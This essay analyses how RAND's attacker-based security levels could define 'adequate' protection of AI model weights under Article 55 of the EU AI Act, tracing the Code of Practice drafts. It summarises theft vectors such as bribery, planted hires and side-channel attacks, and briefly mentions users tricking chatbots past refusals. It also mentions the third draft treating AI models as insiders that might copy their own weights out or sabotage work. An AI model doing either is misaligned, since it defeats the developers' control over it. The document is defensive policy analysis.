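# Attacker-Based Security Levels as a Test of Adequate Protection for AI Model Weights in EU Law

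## The EU duty to protect powerful AI models from theft

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on AI. Much of it concerns particular uses, such as software that screens job applicants, but one chapter covers the large models on which such software runs. In that chapter, Article 55 places extra duties on the companies that develop the most capable models. One duty is to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model, but the Act does not define "adequate".

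The main thing to protect is a model's weights, which the EU's Code of Practice calls parameters. These are the billions of numbers that a company gradually adjusts during training until the model's output is good, and they contain everything the model has learned. Training a leading model takes a great deal of money and computing, but copying it takes very little of either because the weights are just a file that fits on a few storage drives.

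### What a thief gains

People who use a commercial model normally have no access to its weights. They send requests to the company's servers, which run the model and return only the answers. The company can therefore filter requests and answers, keep logs, close the account of someone who seems to be working on a weapon, and replace the model when a fault is found. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on private hardware without these controls. Companies also train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A copy retains that training, but its holder can undo much of it with a modest amount of further training.

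Nor can anyone take the copy back. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a spokesman for the European Commission, Thomas Regnier, on what the Commission can do in extreme cases: it can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". An order of that kind works on a company with an address, customers and a turnover. It does nothing about a copy on a stranger's server, which the stranger can copy again. (The company may not even know that the copy exists.)

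A company has commercial reasons to guard its weights, because a rival could use them. But much of the harm from a theft could fall on people who are neither its shareholders nor its customers. A company that counts only its own losses will probably spend too little on preventing theft, which is the basic case for a legal duty.

### Which models and which companies

The duty covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk ("systemic-risk models"). A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. The Act's definition, reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, says a systemic risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through its effects on matters such as public health, security or fundamental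 rights. The European Commission more plainly describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact, so the category changes as the technology advances.

The European Commission presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). This is a hundred times the 10^23 above which its guidelines treat a language-generating model as general-purpose. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a provider whose model meets the criteria can argue to the Commission that the model's particular characteristics make it safe enough to avoid the systemic-risk label. The Commission has had the 10^25 threshold under review in 2026. The threshold measures how much computing went into a model, which is at best a rough guide to what a thief could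 do with it.

The duty falls on the provider, meaning the company that develops a model, or has one developed for it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for the model. Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers established inside or outside the Union. Article 55 does not limit the duty to servers in the EU, so a company that sells access in Europe but stores its weights in Texas has to protect them there. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases.

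The timing of the duty leaves a gap. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, but their weights are worth stealing from the day training ends, if not earlier. The Commission's FAQ narrows this gap somewhat by extending the rules to models that a company uses only internally, where that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the Union. The recitals narrow it further.

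### The wording of the duty

Article 55(1)(d) requires providers of systemic-risk models to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and "the physical infrastructure of the model". The clause does not mention weights, though a duty to protect a model would mean little if it excluded them. It also lacks even a rough standard like the one in the duty to test models for dangerous capabilities, which requires providers to use protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art".

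Further guidance has to come from the recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law that give the legislators' reasons. Recitals create no duties on their own, but courts use them to interpret unclear articles. Two are relevant. The European Commission's text of *Recital 114* repeats the phrase about an adequate level of protection and adds that this protection applies whether the provider supplies the model on its own or inside a larger product. It also calls for appropriate measures throughout the model's life.

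The European Commission's text of *Recital 115* is more useful. It states that protection should extend, "if appropriate", along the model's entire lifecycle, which would include the months before release. It also lists what providers should bear in mind: accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft of the model. Some of these go well beyond theft, as when a user circumvents a safety measure by tricking a chatbot into dropping its refusals.

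The same recital does include weights in its list of things to secure, along with algorithms, servers and data sets. The measures it suggests include operational security, written policies, established technical solutions and controls on digital and physical access. These measures should be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved".

A provider can learn from the Act what might go wrong and what sort of measures could help, but not whom the measures have to stop. Article 55(1)(d) and the two recitals specify neither an attacker nor a level of protection. This matters because nearly every measure on the list comes in weak and strong forms. A locked server room with a badge reader, for example, is a physical access control that will keep out a curious employee from another department but not an intelligence service that has recruited the person with the badge. A company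 that stops at the badge reader and one that plans for the intelligence service could both claim to have followed recital 115.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026 but added no detail to this duty. It postponed many of the rules on high-risk uses of AI, but did not change Articles 51 to 55 or the article on fines for model providers. The law firm Steptoe also notes that the amendment neither suspends nor defers the obligations on general-purpose models. The amendment did change the legal standing of codes of practice, which affects how a provider can show that it complies.

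### Three ways to show compliance

Article 55(2) gives providers three routes, and they differ in how much legal comfort each offers.

Most of the current discussion concerns the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code from July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. The Code's Commitment 6, as reproduced on cop-reader.pages.dev, uses the Act's phrase "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" and links it to keeping the risks from theft and unauthorised access acceptable.

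A provider that follows the Code gives the Commission a recognised kind of evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still find that evidence insufficient. The European Parliament and Council wrote in recital 41 of the 2026 amendment that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) contains a similar warning about the copyright chapter, where compliance ultimately depends on the national courts and the Court of Justice of the EU.

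The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, a formal legal measure. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment. Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, but this presumably now means one that the Commission has "assessed as adequate", the phrase the recital uses for codes that providers rely on.

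A harmonised standard would give a provider much more, because compliance with it brings a presumption of conformity. The provider counts as having met its duty unless someone shows otherwise. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. The presumption covers only what the standard covers. If a standard covered access controls but not staff vetting, a provider could not use it to show that its vetting was good enough. No harmonised standard for Article 55 exists yet. Whoever drafts one will have to decide, explicitly or implicitly, which attackers it is meant to stop.

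A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The provider is free to design its own security and make its own case for it, but this option comes with the least guidance, because both the duty and the alternative depend on the word "adequate", which is undefined.

Each route to compliance requires someone to define "adequate". Under the Code, the provider proposes a definition first, while under a harmonised standard, the standards body would define it at the Commission's request. A provider that uses neither argues directly to the Commission that its protection is adequate.

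### Dates, powers and fines

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Some systemic-risk models may therefore still be in their grace period.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is responsible for enforcement. (Where the Act refers to the AI Office, it means the Commission.) *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the powers that took effect in August. The AI Office can demand documents and information, evaluate a model and obtain access to it for that purpose, order corrective measures, and impose fines. The article adds that companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, including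 on cybersecurity grounds. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any provider with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that a provider can be fined solely for refusing a request for information.

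A provider could thus face a large penalty for falling short of a standard that nobody has written down. A 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, could help define that standard. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, from amateurs at SL1 to the top operations of the leading states at SL5. Whether or not EU law adopts such a scale, anyone who applies Article 55(1)(d) has to decide how much protection is enough and against which attackers.

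## The five security levels and the attackers they are built for

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) aims to give AI companies and policymakers shared terms for discussing how well a company protects a model. Some companies had already promised more security for more dangerous models, but their policies did not yet include concrete plans. The report sorts attacks into five classes by the resources behind them, lists the ways someone could steal weights, and estimates which classes could carry out each one. It then describes the protection needed against each class.

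The RAND report (2024) succeeds an interim report from 2023 and is based mainly on interviews with 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies (those that build the most advanced models of their time), eight of them in security. The others were six government specialists in information security, six prominent experts from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialists in insider threats. RAND also searched academic papers, government documents, commercial security reports and the press, largely to find real cases to set beside what the experts said.

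### Five classes of attack

The five attacker classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), describe individual operations rather than organisations. A leading state can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A capable hacker group that spends little effort on a low-priority target counts as OC2 for that attack.

| Class | People and skill | Time | Budget | Starting position |
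|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No attack infrastructure and no access to the target |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals, or an insider with much less expertise and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has significant access |
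| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in cybersecurity, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people in the same range of fields, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades, plus the state resources of OC4 |

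Each class is defined by the people, time, money and access an attacker has. The class names are only examples, so a criminal gang with enough of all four would belong in OC4. The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. The authors describe the classes as thresholds along a continuum, and an operation with a budget of $100 million would fall between OC4 and OC5.

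OC3 is unusual because it groups a disgruntled researcher, who may know little about hacking but can already reach the weights, with ten professional criminals who start outside the company. Nevo and colleagues put them in the same class because a robust defence costs about the same in either case. The necessary measures only partly overlap, so a company that wants to stop this class has to take both sets.

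### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring a thief closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four are more or less ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing someone's credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, perhaps through a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine. A fifth is specific to AI and includes attempts to reconstruct a model from its answers. The remaining four are access to data or networks that are hard to reach (such as a computer with no outside connection), physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence (getting at the weights through people).

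Most of the vectors have been used in a documented attack on a real system. The list includes a few others because several experts vouched for cases that are not public, or because most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely. One open route, such as an employee who takes a bribe, is usually enough to compromise a company's security, even if its software defences are strong.

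The authors then estimated how likely each class of attacker is to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. Experts gave initial estimates, commented on the authors' tentative scores, and debated them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the scores are rough summaries of opinion rather than calculated averages. The authors disregarded an expert's opinion that an attack was infeasible for a class of attacker if that class had demonstrably carried it out.

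Human intelligence shows how the scores work:

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Blackmailing or threatening staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired (candidate placement) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Leverage over the organisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Access that the organisation itself approves | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

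Amateurs and lone professionals have little chance with any of these methods. A criminal syndicate has a 60–80% chance of succeeding with bribery or extortion, the same as a standard state operation (OC4). Getting an agent through a company's hiring process takes more patience and influence. A syndicate would probably fail, while OC4 has about an even chance and OC5 has a more than 80% chance. A company that fears either syndicates or states therefore has to worry about the loyalty of its existing staff, and if it fears states, it also has to worry about whom it hires.

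These percentages assume that the target is an average technology company with only commonplace security, roughly SL1, so they do not show how a well-defended AI company would fare. Success means a useful step towards stealing the weights, not necessarily the theft itself. Each percentage is for a single operation by the most capable attacker in the class. If five independent attempts each have a 20% chance, the chance that at least one works is about two in three.

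Nine of the 38 vectors score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. (The paper's text gives the number as eight, and its summary gives it as "about a dozen".) Besides candidate placement, they include armed break-ins and side-channel attacks, in which a spy picks up signals that a machine gives off unintentionally. These nine are the main reason protection against states differs so much from protection against criminals.

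The scores for states are also the least certain. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about the weaker attackers, but much less about OC4 and OC5 or about attacks that involve buildings, suppliers and people. The authors suspect they have underestimated the threat, partly because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents with humans in offensive cyber operations. If novices can now use AI agents for this work, the 2024 scores for OC1 are probably too low.

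### What a security level promises

Each security level describes a system that can stop the class of attacker with the same number. An SL1 system can "likely thwart" amateur attempts. SL2 adds most opportunistic efforts by professionals, SL3 adds cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and SL4 adds most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. The wording is weaker for an SL5 system, which "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the top institutions.

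"Likely" is a prediction that the defence will usually hold, whereas "could plausibly be claimed" requires only that a reasonable person could make the case. The more cautious wording is justified, since some of the experts consulted thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

The word "most" also matters at SL4. A leading state can mount more than a hundred such operations a year, so some could succeed against companies that meet SL4. A successful theft would therefore not prove that the victim had fallen short of it.

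Each definition comes with a benchmark, a list of measures that the authors estimate to be the minimum for that level. Because the definition concerns the result rather than the means, a company could in principle reach SL3 with a somewhat different set of measures. The benchmarks are meant to cover a model wherever it is in use: during training, in research, inside the company, behind a public service, and on a customer's own machines.

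*Securing AI Model Weights* assigns each measure to a security level by finding the lowest attacker class that scores above 1 on the attack the measure counters. Bribery, for instance, scores 1 at OC2 and 4 at OC3, so defences against it start at SL3, while defences against planted job candidates start at SL4. The lists were then adjusted by judgement, over several rounds with experts, to allow for how measures interact and for the need for backup when one fails.

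### From ordinary security to SL3

A company reaches SL1 by using modern devices, a reputable cloud provider and sensible settings. Staff log in with more than a password, the company restricts and logs access to sensitive files, and new employees receive basic security training. *Securing AI Model Weights* advises companies at this level to buy standard security products, because a home-made system is more likely to introduce flaws than to remove them. According to the report, SL1 is reliable only against the most trivial attackers.

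SL2 applies good industry practice everywhere, mainly to avoid blind spots. The company keeps the weights only on servers and never on laptops, encrypts them in storage and in transit, tracks every copy on its network, and logs all sensitive interactions. Guards control entry to the data centres. The company also has outsiders review its security, checks its suppliers' security, and pays people who report vulnerabilities. Many well-run companies already do much of this.

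SL2 is not designed to stop insider threats, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at this level. A company could therefore meet the whole benchmark and still lose its model to a disgruntled engineer with the necessary permissions.

SL3 assumes that the attacker already has some access or ability that the company does not expect. The attacker may work at the company, may have stolen an employee's laptop, or may know of a "zero-day", a software flaw that its maker has not yet found or fixed. The company therefore has to limit what people can do once they are in, as well as keep strangers out.

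The most important change at SL3 is probably in how staff use the weights. Researchers and engineers need to run and modify a model, but they seldom need to read the file itself. They work instead through a software interface that allows this work but makes the weights hard to copy. The interface's code does only a few simple things and relies on as little outside software as possible, since every extra function gives an attacker something to exploit. The company also reduces the number of people with access and requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions.

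SL3 then adds monitoring of those who still have access. Staff review sensitive interactions by hand, software checks for unusual behaviour, and a dedicated programme deals with insider threats. Employees know that the company monitors their use of the weights, which may deter some of them. The company also sets decoys for intruders and regularly searches its premises for unauthorised people and devices. It limits how many requests each customer account can send to the model, which makes it harder to collect answers and use them to imitate the model.

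Testing is also much tougher under SL3. SL2 requires outside reviews, while SL3 requires the company to hire an elite team, give it substantial funding and access to designs and code, and have it simulate attacks by both insiders and outsiders. Supply-chain checks cover even the air conditioners. SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, so that a thief who defeats one still faces the other.

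### SL4 and SL5

A company at SL3 still trusts a lot of software. SL4 requires it to trust much less, because a state may hold many zero-days and other tools years ahead of public knowledge, and an attacker who takes over a program can switch off any rule it enforces. RAND's benchmark therefore puts the critical safeguards into hardware, which may mean changing how data centres are built.

One such safeguard is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Frontier models take up terabytes, while the text of an answer is tiny. Copying one terabyte at one megabyte a second would take more than eleven days, and an intruder could not speed this up by changing a setting. The experts argued heatedly about the idea. Some thought it extremely useful and barely disruptive to legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and severely disruptive.

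Confidential computing was much less controversial. It uses special processor features to protect data while the processor is working on it, when ordinary encryption no longer helps. The experts overwhelmingly saw it as an important next step, although the authors judged in mid-2024 that it was not yet ready for production use.

At SL4, the company also isolates the storage of weights, protects it against eavesdropping and the simplest side-channel attacks, and bans personal devices nearby. It audits the code inside the hardware that its staff use. Its security team includes people who have dealt with intelligence agencies and can find zero-days themselves. The team repeatedly tries to steal the company's weights to see whether anyone notices.

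SL4 also demands more of people and management. A company at this level occasionally tests its employees' integrity and vets its investors, who might otherwise use their influence on behalf of a state. Its security team has the authority to refuse compromises that other departments want. It has four independent layers of security, up from two at SL3. These measures reduce convenience and productivity far more than the earlier steps did, and the experts began to disagree at this level about which measures were worth having at all.

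SL5 requires the most isolation of the five levels. Except when the model is serving users, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, and nobody may go near them unsupervised. Hardware and software must come from inside the company or from an extremely reliable source. The safeguards match those for top-secret government information, and the number of independent layers doubles again, to eight. The company provides personal protection for executives and others who handle sensitive material. Engineers may not plug in an outside device to repair a critical system that breaks down.

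*Securing AI Model Weights* stated in 2024 that reaching SL5 was not yet possible. It left out any measure that needed new research or might prove infeasible, but some of the remaining measures still had to be developed. It said this might take around five years and would probably require help from national security agencies. A later document, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, begins to turn the level into detailed requirements.

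### What the benchmarks are for

Experts agreed less about the higher levels. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and at SL3 some wanted slightly more or slightly less. They disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5, and at least one thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, including states. Some experts insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others called that limit unnecessary or unworkable. The SL3 list therefore has considerably firmer support than the lists for SL4 and SL5.

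Nevo and colleagues write that the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They offer the benchmarks as a starting point for security teams to adapt to their own systems, and expect the lists to need correction over time. A company can use a benchmark to see whether it consistently falls short of what experts expect or reaches the same goal by slightly different means.

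Yet the authors also had regulation in mind. They note that general security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels and towards letting each organisation set its own requirements. This works reasonably well when an organisation mostly bears its own losses. When a failure would hurt many other people, they see a problem, because companies can reach wildly different conclusions about how much security is enough. The same problem arises from the undefined word "adequate" in Article 55. The authors wanted policymakers to be able to discuss a company's security with it, "whether through regulation or voluntary commitments", and a common scale helps with that even if nobody treats the lists of measures as law. (Critics dispute whether the definitions are precise enough for legal use.)

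The report leaves others to decide which model needs which level, but it names some relevant considerations, such as how capable the model is, whether it could threaten national security, and whether similar capabilities are already available elsewhere. The scheme does not cover models whose weights are public, because guarding one copy does not protect weights that anyone can download.

The scheme is also narrower than the EU duty. It covers only theft, copying and imitation of the weights, not sabotage of a model or misuse through its normal interface, so a company at SL4 could still have a chatbot that is easy to trick.

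### The 2026 extension to algorithmic insights

Recital 115 of the AI Act covers algorithms as well as weights. RAND extended its framework in that direction in July 2026 with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which addresses the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. A thief with the computing power and engineers to use these methods could improve several generations of models, whereas stolen weights provide one working model.

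Know-how is harder to protect than a file. It exists in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and someone can give away a valuable idea in a short conversation. Limiting the data that leaves a server room does little to prevent that. The authors list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as before. Most come from the 2024 report, but six are new, including looking over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of an employee in conversation, and learning secrets from former staff.

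Twenty experts helped develop the new levels. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed remotely in their own time. The experts judged several attack methods feasible even for OC1 attackers, mainly because these methods exploit carelessness rather than technical weakness. They were most worried about human intelligence operations.

The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, use the same five classes of attacker as the weight levels. They build on the weight levels, so ISL3 includes the SL3 measures and adds more. A company may still choose different targets for the two assets, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its methods. The central principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2 this is an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with those who need it. ISL3 requires formal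 compartments with lists of authorised people, ISL4 separates the compartments cryptographically, and ISL5 bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. ISL5 also rules out remote work on the protected methods, and its measures include on-site living quarters.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their framework as "conditional rather than prescriptive". It sets out what an organisation would probably have to do if it wishes, or "is expected", to protect a particular insight against a particular class of attacker. The words "is expected" could cover a requirement set by a regulator, who would first have to decide what needs protecting and from whom.

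## The case for a fixed minimum level

The simplest way to define "adequate" is to require every provider under Article 55 to reach one fixed security level. A provider could do more, but it could not use its own risk assessment to justify doing less. Two drafts of the Code of Practice took this approach with SL3, the level that should stop criminal syndicates and insiders but not states. Those drafts contain the fullest case for a fixed minimum, although the final Code lets each provider specify which attackers its security should stop.

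The AI Office appointed independent experts to write the Code. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the group responsible for technical safeguards, with Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar as vice-chairs. About 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and workshops, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), and they could comment on each draft in writing.

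### How SL3 entered the Code

The European Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). The draft called for companies to match their security to the risks of the model, but it named no security level. It suggested four broad kinds of measure: protecting the weights in storage, in transit and in use, controlling access to them, testing the defences, and screening for insider threats. The chairs left open which cybersecurity standards should apply to which degree of risk.

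This was hardly more specific than the Act. Hyperdimensional, an AI policy newsletter, complained that in many places the first draft "merely gestures at answers" to the questions it raised. The complaint was about the whole draft, but it fits the security provisions well.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) followed on 19 December. Its Commitment 12 required measures to thwart theft by "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors", including insiders, "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". The draft encouraged, but did not require, companies that expected state attackers to work towards SL4 or above.

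The chairs said they had specified a level "that we believe to be appropriate" for companies that sign the Code because people had asked for more concrete measures. They expected comments on the choice. They did not explain there why they had chosen SL3 over SL2 or SL4, but the RAND report suggests a reason. SL3 is the lowest level that deals with insiders, and it has fairly broad support among the experts RAND consulted, who disagreed about the fundamentals above that level.

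### From a list of measures to a goal

Commitment 12 came with long lists of measures companies would have to take. They would filter emails for phishing, check the backgrounds of staff who might gain access to the weights, and keep a register of every device that held a copy. They would encrypt the weights with at least 256-bit security and store the keys on a dedicated chip. One proposed indicator of success was that these measures protected 100% of the copies of any unreleased weights.

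The second draft's list of measures differed from RAND's SL3 benchmark, which is itself a list of measures. For example, the draft included confidential computing "once available and practical", a measure RAND places at SL4. A company could reasonably have wondered whether it had to follow RAND's list, the Code's list or both.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (11 March 2025) resolved most of this. Commitment II.7 required companies to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". The change from "benchmark" to "goal" matters because RAND defines SL3 by its result, and the benchmark is only an estimate of what achieving that result requires. The draft kept most of the listed measures, but as "illustrative examples". A company could use a different measure instead, provided that criminals and insiders would still probably fail to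 steal the weights.

In a note on the changes, the chairs explained that people had complained about "the prescriptiveness of security measures", so they had adopted an "outcome-based approach" that prescribed no specific tools or techniques. They also removed the numerical indicators. Companies still had some fixed reference points, because their measures had to accord with technical standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used international standard for managing information security.

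The flexibility made it harder for companies to know whether they had complied. A company can check that it has completed a list of required measures, but to show that it has met a goal, it has to persuade the AI Office that its defences would probably stop ten experienced professionals with a million dollars, or an employee with legitimate access. Outside testing can support such a claim but cannot prove it.

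The third draft also went beyond RAND's definition of SL3. It applied the level to "associated assets" such as training code and algorithmic insights, whereas RAND's 2024 levels cover only weights. (RAND's separate levels for algorithmic insights came more than a year later.) The draft also treated AI models as possible insiders, which might copy their own weights out of the company or sabotage its work. So a company that met RAND's definition of SL3 exactly could have fallen short of the Code.

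The minimum would have applied from before training until the company securely deleted the weights or decided to release them. This would have closed much of the gap the Act leaves before release. Companies could prioritize the riskiest versions, for example later checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training) over earlier ones.

### When SL3 would not be enough

Under Measure II.7.8 of the third draft, a company had to "advance research on and implement" protection in line with at least SL4 if it could "reasonably foresee" an OC4 attack, which is a standard operation by a leading state. The second draft had only encouraged this, and only where a company expected state attackers. The new test was also harder to avoid, because the AI Office could consider what a sensible company would have expected, even if the company claimed that it did not expect an attack.

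For the largest companies, this might have made SL4 the real minimum. Leading states can run so many OC4 operations a year that a company with one of the world's best models would have struggled to argue that none would target it. The fixed SL3 minimum would then have mattered mainly for companies whose models were less attractive to attackers.

An illustrative box elsewhere in the draft tied SL4 to the model's abilities instead. In its example, the company would need SL4 protection before its model could carry out cyberattacks without human help, at the scale of a well-funded state agency and at no greater cost than human experts. However, according to the box, such measures "do not yet exist and are the subject of active research".

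The chairs wrote that the box only illustrated how a company might structure its risk tiers and that they did not endorse its content. Still, other provisions required companies to have suitable protection in place before a model reached a given tier, and to state in advance when they would stop because they lacked that protection. A company that adopted the example as written would therefore have had to keep its models below the capability level in the example until someone had built SL4.

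It is less clear what Measure II.7.8 would have required in the meantime. A company that foresaw an OC4 attack had to implement protection that, according to the box, did not exist. Perhaps serious research would have been enough for a while, but the measure required companies to "implement" protection as well as to "advance research".

### Arguments for a common minimum

Supporters can argue first that a fixed minimum gives providers legal certainty. One of the chairs' drafting principles was that providers "should have a clear understanding of how to meet Measures". A company that knows it must stop an OC3 attack can plan its defences, estimate their cost, and hire testers to imitate such an attack. If it knows only that its protection must be "adequate", it has to guess what the AI Office will accept and risks a large fine if it guesses wrong.

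A minimum is also easy to write into a company's policy. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template for the safety frameworks that the Code requires. The version based on the Code's third draft called for measures "meeting at least RAND SL3 security goals", with stronger security for riskier models. This is evidence that the rule was usable, though METR (2025) notes that the template does not necessarily represent its own idea of a good framework.

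Industry groups also wanted legal certainty, though not necessarily through a fixed minimum level. Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, told Euronews (2025) that the third draft "continues to fall short of providing companies with the legal certainty" they need. He objected mainly to the rules on copyright, transparency and outside risk assessments. But a trade association that asks for certainty cannot easily object to a named level merely because it is definite.

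Another argument is that compliance is much easier to assess if every company aims at the same target. The chairs wanted the Code to "enable the AI Office to assess compliance". Without a shared target, the AI Office might have to compare a company that planned for organised crime with one that planned only for careless staff, and both might have met the goals they set themselves. The second draft had also required companies to place their risk tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale". The chairs dropped that requirement in March 2025 to give companies more freedom, which made a shared security level more useful for comparing them.

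The preamble also refers to "a level playing field" in the AI market as a whole, and the same reasoning applies to security. SL3 costs money and makes research less convenient, so a company that skipped it could release models sooner and more cheaply. A common minimum removes that advantage, at least among companies that comply.

This argument is stronger than an ordinary appeal to fair competition because thieves can choose their target. If five companies have models of similar ability and four of them reach SL3, a criminal group will go to the fifth. The four careful companies will have spent their money without doing much to keep that ability out of criminal hands. What matters to the public is therefore closer to the weakest protection among the five than to the average. (If one of the five publishes its weights, the protection at the other four matters much less.)

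Support from outside the drafting group was more general. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) counted 30 uses of "are encouraged" in the second draft and recommended firm requirements instead. The sentence on SL4 was one of the 30, and the third draft made it a requirement. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee's *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2025) backed the inclusion of good security practice and proposed adding a plan for handling breaches. The committee did not question SL3 in any of its 14 recommendations, but that is not an endorsement.

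### Objections and replies

The most direct criticism of the security provisions came from *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register. It objected to "overly prescriptive expectations for security mitigations", including the rules on how to protect stored weights. It called for measures based on risks and outcomes, and for the Code to leave the details to technical standards where feasible. It also argued that the rules should distinguish between assets with different risks.

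The third draft addressed much of this criticism. The chairs turned the compulsory lists into examples, focused on the outcome and let companies deal with the riskiest versions first. They kept SL3, because they could set a minimum result without prescribing how to achieve it. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another unsigned paper in the register, makes many objections to the new text but none to the SL3 minimum. On security, it suggests only merging Commitment II.7 with overlapping commitments. One paper is weak evidence of industry opinion, but it suggests that the lists had bothered companies more than the SL3 minimum had.

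CCIA Europe (2024) made a different complaint, that the second draft would "introduce measures that directly threaten the safety and security of AI models". Naming a security level is unlikely to do so. A thief would learn which attackers the company has prepared for but not how, and the draft let companies withhold any detail that would weaken their defences.

Some critics objected to where the rule came from. eco, the German internet industry association, argued that the AI Act already struck a democratic balance and that any additions had to go through "a legislative procedure". This objection is especially strong against SL3, which comes from a private American report. ACM Europe's committee preferred standards from the European bodies CEN, CENELEC or ETSI. The chairs could reply that the Code is voluntary, that "or equivalent" let companies use another scale, and that the Code is only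 an interim measure until a harmonised standard arrives. This reply would be more convincing if the draft had explained how a company could prove equivalence.

The burden on smaller firms is harder to dismiss. The *Code of Practice Position Paper* from the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, welcomed some of the third draft's concessions to small firms. But it warned that the safety and security section would still take "significant institutional and financial resources", making compliance harder for European providers. The chairs had promised simpler compliance for small firms "where appropriate", and other parts of the draft exempt them from certain duties. Commitment II.7 has no such exemption, so a start-up would have needed the same protection against insiders as a company with thousands of engineers.

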